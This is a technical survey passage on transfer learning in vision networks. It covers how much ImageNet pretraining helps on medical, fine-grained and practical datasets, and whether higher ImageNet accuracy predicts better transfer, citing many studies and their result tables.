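Both of Yosinski's tasks came from ImageNet. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer to medical images, where the signs of disease may be a few tiny red dots in a large picture with no central object. Its main dataset had about 250,000 training photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. The study also used about 223,000 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection.

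They trained ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and a family of small networks called CBR, which have four or five simple convolutional layers. The table shows the mean AUC on retinal photographs over three runs, in percent.

| Network | Weights (millions) | From scratch | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
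| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

Pretraining added at most 0.3 points. The smallest network scored within a point of ResNet-50 with less than 5% of its weights. But on ImageNet, the smallest network's top five predictions include the correct label only 73.5% of the time, compared with 92% for ResNet-50.

On chest X-rays, pretraining on ImageNet changed ResNet-50's AUC by −1.1 to +0.6 points across five conditions, which is within the variation between runs. But the smallest network gained about five points on edema, or fluid in the lungs (84.9 to 89.8). *CheXtransfer* (2021) later found that pretraining improved performance on chest X-rays for 12 of 16 architectures.

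Pretraining mattered more when Raghu and colleagues cut the training set to 5,000 retinal photographs. ResNet-50 then scored 92.2 from scratch and 94.6 with ImageNet weights. Two networks about a third of its size both scored 93.6 from scratch, and 93.9 and 93.7 with ImageNet weights. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining mostly helps networks that are too large for the data. That would explain why the smaller networks beat ResNet-50 when all three were trained from scratch. But the pretrained ResNet-50 had the highest score, so it would be the best choice of the three for 5,000 photographs.

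### Keeping the scale and discarding the features

To separate the two properties, Raghu and colleagues computed the mean and variance of the pretrained weights in each layer, then drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. ResNet-50's first layer, for example, has 64 filters that each cover 7 × 7 positions in three colours, or 9,408 weights. The replacements are about as large as the originals, but a filter that used to pick out diagonal edges now contains only noise.

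The scale of the weights can matter because every layer multiplies its input by its weights. If the weights throughout a deep network are slightly too large or too small, the signal grows or fades from layer to layer, and training has to correct this before it can make much progress. The table gives ResNet-50's AUC on retinal photographs for different training sets.

| Training images | Random weights | Mean and variance only | ImageNet weights |
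|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | not tested | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, the right scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points that ImageNet weights added. With 50,000, it accounted for half of a much smaller gain. Raghu and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these scores, so the fractions are rough.

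Copying only the mean and variance of the pretrained weights also sped up training considerably on the retinal photographs and on four of the five chest conditions, though less so in the small networks. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer gave about the same speed. Raghu and colleagues inferred that any further speed-up would have to come from how the weights relate to one another.

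They then copied the real pretrained weights into the lower layers only, up to a chosen depth, gave the rest random weights, and trained the whole network. They counted the steps it took to reach an AUC of 91%. Each additional block of copied layers saved fewer steps than the one before, and the largest single saving came from the first layer, which holds only 0.04% of the weights. Gabor filters, which are striped patches generated from a formula and similar to those networks learn from photographs, worked just as well in that layer. So the first layer's pretrained features are useful, but they are simple enough to obtain without ImageNet.

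The results for accuracy differ from those for speed. With 5,000 images, copying only the first layer raised the AUC from 92.2 to 92.9, whereas copying all layers raised it to 94.6. Most of the gain on this small dataset therefore came from layers above the first.

Raghu and colleagues also checked for the co-adaptation problem on both medical datasets. They froze the lower layers and found little difference between starting the upper layers from pretrained weights and starting them from random ones. They suggested that the upper layers had to change so much for medical images that training produced a suitable arrangement from either starting point.

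### Images with no visual structure left

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, left the pretrained weights intact and damaged the images. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and from ImageNet weights on four target datasets of 50,000 training images each: chest X-rays, and three sets that show the same 345 classes as photographs, clip art or quick doodles. Pretraining helped on all four and most on photographs, as the feature reuse hypothesis predicts. On clip art, it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 74.3%.

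Next, they cut every image in the three object datasets into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave parts of objects recognisable, but one-pixel blocks turn the image into coloured noise, with no edges or wheels for the network to detect. Only the distribution of pixel values survives, for instance how much dark blue the image contains.

Smaller blocks made the task harder for every network. On photographs and clip art, the relative accuracy advantage of pretraining also shrank with the block size, so much of it must have come from visual features. It did not shrink on doodles. Pretrained networks learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically as the blocks got smaller.

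Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that features matter a great deal, but that pretraining also carries over low-level statistics of images, which mainly speed up training. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of information about typical pixel values from the effect of well-scaled weights, because a pretrained network has both. They also used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, which probably made training depend more on the size of the starting weights, because no layers rescaled the signal.

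A further test supports treating speed and accuracy as separate benefits. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks saved at many points during ImageNet pretraining. The gain in speed levelled off after about 10 passes through ImageNet. Final accuracy kept improving up to about pass 60 on photographs and clip art, but only up to about pass 10 on doodles. We would expect this pattern if the speed-up comes from scale and simple filters, which a network acquires early.

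### Networks that end up in the same region

Researchers often picture a network's loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights, so training is a walk downhill. Neyshabur and colleagues checked whether two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights finish in the same valley. They took the two final sets of weights, Θ₁ and Θ₂, and tested the networks on the straight line between them:

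Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, with λ between 0 and 1

On the line between two networks' weights, the point λ = 0.5 is the average of the two. Averaging two good networks normally gives a poor one, and this happened with pairs trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. Performance did not drop this way between fine-tuned networks, and some points on the line did slightly better than either network. This held even when one network had trained on photographs and the other on doodles.

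The fine-tuned pairs were also much more alike in other ways. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, against 822 for the pairs trained from scratch. On X-rays, their features after the first group of layers had a similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, against less than 0.01 for the pairs trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues add that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. By their counts for clip art, two fine-tuned networks shared about 84% of their errors, and two trained from scratch shared about 87%.

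The shared region shows that fine-tuning keeps most of what the network started with, but not that the retained features cause the higher accuracy. Pairs of networks fine-tuned on X-rays also stayed in one region, although pretraining helps much less there than on photographs. Later work also suggests that a common starting point is often enough to keep networks in the same region. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks which share an early part of their training can usually be joined by a straight line of low loss, and these fine-tuned networks share all of their pretraining.

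Networks fine-tuned from the same weights do not always stay in the same region, however. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compares a fine-tuned network with a copy slightly disturbed during fine-tuning. The barrier between the two was higher when fine-tuning started from a later pretraining checkpoint and when the disturbance came earlier. The experiments included ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on small photographs, so a lack of barriers is common but not guaranteed for networks of this kind.

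### Five medical datasets

Raghu and colleagues studied convolutional networks on two very large datasets. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) covered a wider range, with five datasets and four networks of similar size, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) and two transformers (DeiT-S and Swin-T). Each network started from random weights, from weights that kept only the pretrained mean and variance of each layer, or from the full ImageNet weights. Matsoukas and colleagues searched separately for a good learning rate for random weights and ran every configuration five times.

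They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the mean and spread of the features that a fixed network computes for two sets of images. A larger distance means the images are less similar. Each cell in the last two columns gives the scores for random weights, mean and variance only, and ImageNet weights, in that order.

| Dataset | Images | Distance | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
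|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
| Lymph node slides | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

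The retinal scores measure agreement with doctors' grades (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), the skin scores are recall, and the others are AUC, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

On the two largest datasets, ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from ImageNet pretraining, which matches what Raghu and colleagues had found. On the three smaller ones it gained between 0.038 and 0.131, and the mean and variance of the pretrained weights accounted for little of that gain. On all five datasets, DeiT-S's best score from random weights was well below its pretrained score, even with more than 200,000 images.

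Convolutional networks are built to combine nearby pixels, because they slide small filters across the image. A plain vision transformer has to learn from data that nearby patches usually belong together, and Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that even the largest public medical datasets are too small to teach it this well. They measured how far apart the patches were that each layer of DeiT-S, a vision transformer, combined. When the network started from random weights that matched only the mean and variance of the pretrained ones, every layer combined patches from across the whole image. When it started from the ImageNet weights themselves, the early layers combined both nearby and distant patches.

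Dividing the gain from the mean and variance alone by the full gain from ImageNet weights gives a rough estimate of how much of the benefit comes from the scale of the weights. Across the 20 combinations of network and dataset, this share is zero or negative in 10 and between 3% and 38% in nine. In the remaining one, ResNet-50 on lymph node slides, the share is about 90%, but the full gain is only 0.012. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute the small gains of both convolutional networks on the two largest datasets mostly to weight statistics. Their chest X-ray scores do not support this, since neither network did better with the mean and variance of the ImageNet weights than with ordinary random weights.

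The two studies also had different results on retinal photographs. Scale alone gave ResNet-50 about 70% of the gain from pretraining in Raghu's experiment with 10,000 images, but only about 7% in Matsoukas's with 3,662. The studies used different photographs, image sizes and scores, and features may matter more on the smaller dataset. Matsoukas and colleagues' figures deserve more weight because they come from five runs and a separate search for learning rates, but no single percentage will hold for every dataset.

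### Attention maps or features in transformers

Vision transformers let researchers ask more precisely what is carried over, because each layer separates two kinds of computation. An attention step lets every image patch collect information from other patches, and the attention map records how much each patch takes from each of the others. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes every patch on its own.

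Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* that attention maps alone account for most of the benefit of pretraining. They started with a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1k with MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden image patches. They then trained a second network, the student, from random weights to classify ImageNet. In one version, the student used the attention maps that the pretrained network computed for each image. In the other, training pushed the student's own maps towards the pretrained ones.

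The student with copied attention maps reached 85.1% accuracy, and the one trained to imitate them reached 85.7%, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Training from scratch reached 83.0%. The student's features resembled the fine-tuned network's no more than the features of a network trained from scratch did. This suggests that the student needed only information about which patches to combine and could learn the rest.

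That conclusion is limited because the pretrained network uses all its weights to produce the maps for every training image, so its features still shape what the student receives. Pretraining and testing also used the same dataset. On three editions of iNaturalist, imitating the maps gave only 63% to 78% of the gain from fine-tuning. For the 2017 edition, accuracy was 49.7% from scratch, 69.3% with imitated maps and 75.9% with fine-tuning. Li and colleagues concluded that pretrained features are necessary for the full gain when the pretraining and target datasets differ.

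Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the test with 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. Transferring attention helped in seven families and hurt in four, including DINOv2 and CLIP (trained on captioned images). The worst student scored 5.1% below a network trained from scratch. The students lacked some components of the pretrained networks, such as learned factors that rescale each layer's output. When the researchers added the missing components with random starting values, transfer helped in all four families.

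They also copied weights instead of maps, either the attention weights or the MLP weights, and then fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Weights copied | DeiT-S | DINOv2 (small) | CLIP (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| Attention only | 71.7 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| MLP only | 77.7 | 69.2 | 74.7 |

Reusing the MLP weights helped much more than reusing the attention weights in every case. DeiT-S's gains are inflated because it had already learned ImageNet's labels, but the other two models had not learned them.

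*Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, found the same thing in transformers with a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. Copying only the attention weights raised one base-size network's ImageNet accuracy from 79.6% to 79.8% and lowered another's from 82.2% to 81.0%. Copying the MLP weights gave most of the benefit, including on small datasets of flowers, pets and food. Networks that also learned to imitate the output of the original attention step could match the fully pretrained transformer.

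These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Attention weights produce useful maps only from the features they were trained with, so copying them into an otherwise random network helps little. A finished attention map, by contrast, already reflects those features. Pretrained transformers therefore pass on both what each patch means and which patches belong together, and copying all the weights remains the simplest way to keep both.

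### Differences by layer, data size and distance

How much each layer's pretrained weights help depends on the type of network. Working with medical images, Matsoukas and colleagues gave the first few blocks their ImageNet weights and the remaining blocks random weights with the same mean and variance, then varied how many blocks got the ImageNet weights. In convolutional networks, each additional block with ImageNet weights helped a little on small datasets, but ImageNet weights made almost no difference at any depth on large ones. In DeiT-S, a vision transformer, accuracy jumped with the first few blocks on every dataset and then levelled off. A version with only the first five of its 12 blocks did about as well as the whole network, so the later ImageNet features were largely unnecessary for these tasks.

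Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse on ImageNet, where attention maps from the last layers helped more than those from the first. The amount of data is a likely reason. A transformer can learn simple local features for itself from 1.28 million photographs and benefits from guidance on how to combine them, but a few thousand medical images are too few for it to learn even the simple features.

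In the medical study, the two largest datasets are also the least similar to ImageNet, so the effects of size and similarity cannot be separated. The earlier experiments varied them one at a time. Raghu and colleagues changed only the number of retinal photographs, and ResNet-50's gain from pretraining fell from 2.4 points at 5,000 images to 0.1 at 100,000. Neyshabur and colleagues kept the number of images at 50,000 and changed the kind of image, and the gain was largest for photographs. Size and similarity to ImageNet therefore each matter on their own, and pretrained features contribute least when a dataset is large and unlike ImageNet.

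The distance between the pretraining data and the target data also affects how much fine-tuning changes the network. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) compares features before and after fine-tuning in transformers that outline organs and tumours in medical scans. On CT scans, the lower and middle layers kept much of their pretrained features, and the largest changes were near the top. On MRI scans, most networks changed considerably at every layer. Pretrained features that change a lot may still have been a useful starting point for fine-tuning.

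When a convolutional network the size of ResNet-50 is trained on more than 100,000 images unlike ImageNet's, pretraining adds very little to its final accuracy. Pretraining does speed up early training, but much of that speedup can come from well-scaled weights with simple edge filters. With 25,000 images or fewer, most of the gain from pretraining seems to come from reused features. They account for at least 60% of the gain in all 12 of Matsoukas's combinations in that range, and the main exception is Raghu's result on 10,000 retinal photographs. For plain vision transformers such as DeiT-S, reused features accounted for more than 80% of the gain on every medical dataset, including the largest.

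## Whether a better ImageNet model is a better starting point

On small datasets, most of the gain from pretraining comes from reusing features, so the quality of those features matters when choosing a pretrained network. People usually choose by ImageNet accuracy. If ImageNet features are general, a network that classifies ImageNet images better should also do better on other tasks. Researchers relied on this assumption for years when they presented an extra point of ImageNet accuracy as progress in computer vision as a whole.

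### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues tested the assumption that a better ImageNet model is a better starting point in the same 2018 study that produced the Stanford Cars results. They trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet-1k with the same settings and got top-1 accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They then tried each network on 12 datasets of food, birds, scenes, textures, cars, aircraft and other subjects, with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. On each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the network's features, fine-tuned the network, and trained the same architecture from scratch.

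Averaging accuracy over such different datasets needs care, because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in 50, whereas going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Kornblith and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy p into log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" (Kornblith et al., 2019) compared the accuracy of 16 networks on ImageNet and on 12 other datasets. It converted accuracies to log odds, a scale on which the step from 50% to 51% is worth 0.04 and the step from 98% to 99% is worth 0.70. It then averaged each network's log odds over the 12 datasets and correlated this average with the network's log odds on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 would mean that the 16 networks lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation was 0.99 for linear probes, 0.96 for fine-tuning and 0.55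 for training from scratch.

The last figure depends on network design alone, and the correlation varied greatly with dataset size. It was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images. On the seven smaller ones it was 0.29, which could be due to chance. Designs that do well on ImageNet therefore tend to do well on other photographs too, provided there are enough images to train them.

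A better network could even make up for less suitable pretraining images. An Inception-v4 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the SUN-397 scenes beat the best published single network pretrained on the Places scenes.

### Training settings that hurt transfer

The correlation of 0.99 holds for networks that share a training recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues ran linear probes on weights that other groups had published, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was weak and not statistically significant. ResNets and DenseNets consistently beat the other networks, several of which score higher on ImageNet.

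The researchers traced the problem to four choices in the recipe for Inception networks, which other groups had copied:

- label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability and to spread the rest over all classes
- dropout, which sets some of the features to zero at random during training
- an auxiliary classifier, an extra output layer attached partway up the network during training
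- batch normalisation without its adjustable scaling weights.

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but their effect on linear probes was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the damage, and dropout and the auxiliary classifier sometimes helped if they stayed on during fine-tuning. An engineer who plans to freeze a downloaded network therefore needs to know how it was trained, and can't tell this from its ImageNet score.

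### Cars and aircraft

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 pairings of network and dataset, but the gain was small on Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft. Inception-v4, the best network on both, reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch on Stanford Cars, and 89.0% and 88.8% on FGVC Aircraft. Kornblith and colleagues attributed the small gains to ImageNet's labels, which include only ten classes of car, while Stanford Cars has 196. ImageNet covers other fine-grained subjects in more detail, with 59 classes of birds and about 45 of fruit, vegetables and dishes.

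ImageNet weights helped on aircraft only when images were very scarce. Training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. The test used the public Inception-v4 weights, but the flaws in the Inception recipe probably don't explain the result, because they matter much less after fine-tuning. Aircraft accuracy hadn't reached a ceiling either, since Ngiam and colleagues got 94.1% with better-matched pretraining images.

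Pretraining did save time. Inception-v4 needed an average of 26 passes over the training data to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer with fine-tuning, compared with 444 from scratch, a 17-fold speed-up.

### Why tighter classes make less useful features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, investigated why label smoothing and similar settings damage features. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine objectives, the formulas that training minimises, and repeated each run eight times. The usual objective, softmax cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. All the alternatives except squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than it did.

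To describe what the objectives did to the features, they measured class separation:

R² = 1 − (average distance between images of the same class) / (average distance between any two images)

The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. If the average distance is 0.2 between images of the same class and 0.4 between any two images, R² is 0.5. An R² of 1 would mean that, within each class, all the feature vectors point in the same direction. The table shows six of the nine objectives, with accuracies in percent.

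| Objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, linear probe | Pets, linear probe | Average of eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
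| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

The networks with the tightest classes had the least useful frozen features. Across the objectives, the Spearman rank correlation (ρ) between class separation and average linear-probe accuracy was −0.93. This measure compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps between values.

Training can lose distinctions that its own task doesn't need. Once a network reliably recognises ImageNet's "sports car" class, for example, it can still lower its training loss by moving the features of all sports cars towards a single point. The differences between models of sports car then make up less and less of the features. This doesn't hurt accuracy on ImageNet, but it greatly reduces accuracy on Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart.

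The nine objectives differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied class separation within one of them, cosine softmax, by changing its temperature. A higher temperature pulls the examples of each class closer together. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but reduced a linear probe's accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. Raising it further to 0.08 reduced accuracy on cars to 25.7%, with no gain on ImageNet.

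Pets are the exception because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Grouping images of the same class tightly helps when the model was pretrained on those classes. The researchers confirmed this by training a new output layer for ImageNet's own classes on 40,000 images, where features with higher separation did much better than those from softmax cross-entropy.

The last column shows why people who always fine-tune may never notice the problem. After fine-tuning, no objective beat softmax cross-entropy by more than 0.2 points on average. The networks had differed only in about the last third of their layers, which fine-tuning changes a lot. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tested only two supervised network designs on ImageNet-1k, and they thought a larger dataset with finer labels might lessen the conflict.

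A newer experiment suggests that the conflict remains. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained six pretrained backbones further on ImageNet-1k and reports large gains on ImageNet and on new photographs of the same classes, but markedly smaller ones on birds and butterflies.

### Which new classes end up together

Class separation measures how tightly a network groups its training classes, but it doesn't predict which new classes the network will handle worse. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, derived an answer for the simplified case of a two-layer network that starts from random weights and takes a single training step. They studied its behaviour as the number of images, the size of each image and the number of features all grow very large together.

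With two training classes, the argument goes as follows:

1. Average the images in each class and take half the difference between the two averages. Call this direction β. It points from one class towards the other.
2. After the training step, the features of a new image x consist mainly of a random part, left over from the starting weights, and a learned part. The learned part depends on x only through the product βᵀx, which measures how far the image lies along β.
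3. If two new images have the same βᵀx, the learned part is the same for both, and only the random part can tell them apart.
4. Let μ be the average image of a new class. The further μ lies along β in either direction, the more alike the features of that class become.
5. Two new classes that lie on opposite sides, so that βᵀμ is positive for one and negative for the other, move apart. Two that lie on the same side move together.

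Each pair of training classes gives a direction that separates them, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 499,500 directions. Many of these are useless for a given task, such as telling two models of sports car apart. The two models differ little along directions that separate dogs from boats, and both fall on the same side along directions that separate sports cars from other things. Adding more dog classes would not help to tell the two cars apart.

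The researchers tested these predictions on ResNets by measuring how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same class, using classes the network had not trained on. Networks did better on subjects related to their training classes in 29 of 32 comparisons. Adding a sample of all ImageNet classes to a set of cars, birds, products or clothes had no clear advantage over adding only the related ImageNet classes.

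They also removed test classes that the network had assigned to the same training class as another test class. This raised the nearest-neighbour score by 2.31 percentage points more than removing the same number of classes at random, although individual results ranged from a loss of 6.04 points to a gain of 12.71.

The theory adds a mechanism to the earlier measurements and explains why ImageNet pretraining could be good for pets and poor for cars in the same network. But it covers far fewer layers and training steps than a 50-layer network trained for a hundred passes through the data. Yoo and colleagues found similar trends in small tests with more layers and steps, but did not prove them.

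### Six practical datasets

The 12 datasets in the 2018 study are standard research benchmarks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) asked whether that study's main finding would hold for images collected to solve practical problems. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent convolutional networks and vision transformers, on six such datasets and searched widely for good training settings. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%.

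For each dataset they fitted a straight line through the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the new task, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Task | Training images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
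| Melanoma in skin photographs | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Eye damage in retinal photographs | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Ten more points on ImageNet would add about 3 points on proteins, 1 on camera traps and half a point or less on everything else. Fang and colleagues treat proteins and camera traps as the two exceptions to a general lack of progress. Even on these two the correlations are low, so the better ImageNet network often scores lower than a worse one. The camera-trap gain makes sense because ImageNet has many animal classes.

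A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy to show differences between networks. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The retinal photographs left plenty of room for improvement, but better ImageNet networks did not do better on them. Fang and colleagues entered some of their networks in the public competition that the dataset came from, which scores agreement with doctors' grades. Stronger random changes to colour and geometry during training raised the score by about 0.03. With larger images and extra data as well, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890, both below the winning entry's 0.936.

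The choice of metric also matters. On melanoma classification, Fang and colleagues found a clearer link with ImageNet performance when they measured accuracy instead of AUC.

### Sixteen networks on chest X-rays

In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on the CheXpert chest X-rays. They trained 16 convolutional networks with and without ImageNet weights, and averaged the AUC over five findings and a "no finding" label. The rank correlation between this average and ImageNet accuracy was 0.06 for the pretrained networks and 0.08 for those trained from scratch, so there was practically no relation.

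The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pretrained networks were too similar to rank reliably. The AUCs of all 16 lay between 0.853 and 0.866, and the margin of error around each was as wide as that range. The AUCs of networks trained from scratch ranged more widely, from 0.814 to 0.866, and still showed no link with ImageNet accuracy, so the second figure is better evidence. Networks found by automated searches for high ImageNet accuracy, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, usually did worse than older families such as ResNet. Ke and colleagues suspect that the searches fitted ImageNet too closely.

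The pretrained weights themselves did help, in 12 of the 16 networks and by about 0.015 on average. The exceptions were ResNet-50, two Inception networks and MNASNet, consistent with Raghu and colleagues' earlier results for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Small networks gained the most, and MobileNetV2 gained 0.040.

These gains may shrink with longer training. Ke and colleagues trained every network for only three passes through the X-rays, and networks that start with random weights usually need far longer to catch up with pretrained ones.

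How engineers adapt a network to X-rays may matter more than which network they choose. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), two ImageNet-pretrained networks differed by 0.8 to 2.0 points of AUC. Full fine-tuning beat a method that trains only small added matrices by 3.0 to 4.2 points.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Today's backbones are trained in more varied ways than those of 2018. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) used linear probes to compare 46 pretrained vision models on nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images in total, including museum specimens, drone video and plankton under a microscope. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average ecology score, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation fell to 0.42, though with so few models the true value could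 be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65.

Stevens estimates that at this level, the model with the higher ImageNet score of two models does worse on ecology tasks about 30% of the time. The table shows some of the best models in their families. Most ecology scores are F1 (which combines precision and recall) averaged over classes.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average of nine ecology tasks | Herbarium plants | Fungi |
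|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 39.0 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 34.2 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 34.4 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 | 53.6 | 27.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 51.0 |

DINOv2 and AIMv2 have the same ImageNet accuracy but are almost 5 points apart on ecology. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, has the lowest ImageNet accuracy in the table and by far the best scores on plants and fungi. But SigLIP 2 has both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest ecology average.

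Two of the nine tasks, recognising individual beluga whales and identifying plankton, hardly distinguish the models. Every model in Stevens's summary scored below 10 on both, which probably adds noise to the average. Stevens also notes that results from frozen features understate what fine-tuning could achieve.

The pattern is similar on tasks that depend on position or depth. *SOCO* (2026) measures ImageNet accuracy by giving each image the label of the training images with the most similar features. Among seven of the encoders it compares, DUNE has the lowest ImageNet accuracy, at 56.6%, but is the best at tracking points through video. I-JEPA, at 60.5%, matches DINOv2 and DINOv3 at judging how an object is turned in space, and beats the original DINO, which has 75.0% on ImageNet. Still, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the two most accurate on ImageNet, are among the best three on all seven other tasks.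 Choosing a network for its high ImageNet accuracy was therefore safe in this group, although it could mean missing the best one for a particular task.

Model size is not a reliable guide either. In the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), which concerns labelling every pixel in outdoor scenes, a supervised network with 3 billion weights scored 66.05, while a DINOv3 network with 840 million scored 74.68. When the researchers kept the network design fixed and changed only the pretraining method, scores still differed by up to 4.7 points.

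On industrial images, a newer architecture may do no better than an older one with the same kind of pretrained weights. Gharbage and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-T, which is more accurate on ImageNet, both from supervised ImageNet weights. The ConvNeXt-T scored much higher on aerial photographs (82.9 against 78.4) and X-rays of castings (29.7 against 24.4), but slightly lower on steel defects (63.0 against 63.3) and rubber ring defects (73.3 against 73.9). Each configuration was run only once, so the last two results are best read as ties.

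### Why the studies disagree

Fang and colleagues found that all 12 datasets in the 2018 study came from the web, often through search engines, as ImageNet did. The 0.99 correlation may therefore show only that progress on one set of web photographs carries over to others. The six practical datasets are also further from ImageNet than those 12 by the Fréchet Inception Distance, the measure that Matsoukas and colleagues used for medical images.

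Other explanations for the difference between the two studies' results are weaker. Fang and colleagues used their own procedure to repeat the 2018 test on one of its datasets, CIFAR-10, and also found a strong correlation. Their procedure was therefore not the cause, and neither was a small number of classes, since CIFAR-10 has only ten. Dataset size is also an unlikely cause, because it was similar in the two studies.

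Whether the images came from the web cannot be the whole explanation, however. Cassava leaves look much more like ImageNet photographs than stained proteins do, but better ImageNet networks helped with the proteins and not with the leaves. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks help on tasks with a lot of room for improvement. The 2018 result probably also looks stronger because it is averaged over 12 datasets, which hides the variation that a practitioner with a single dataset faces.

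Fang and colleagues found strong upward trends between ImageNet accuracy and performance on their practical datasets across models ranging from AlexNet, at 57% on ImageNet, to 83%. These trends weakened when they left out networks below 70%. ImageNet accuracy can therefore distinguish poor networks from decent ones without ranking the decent ones.

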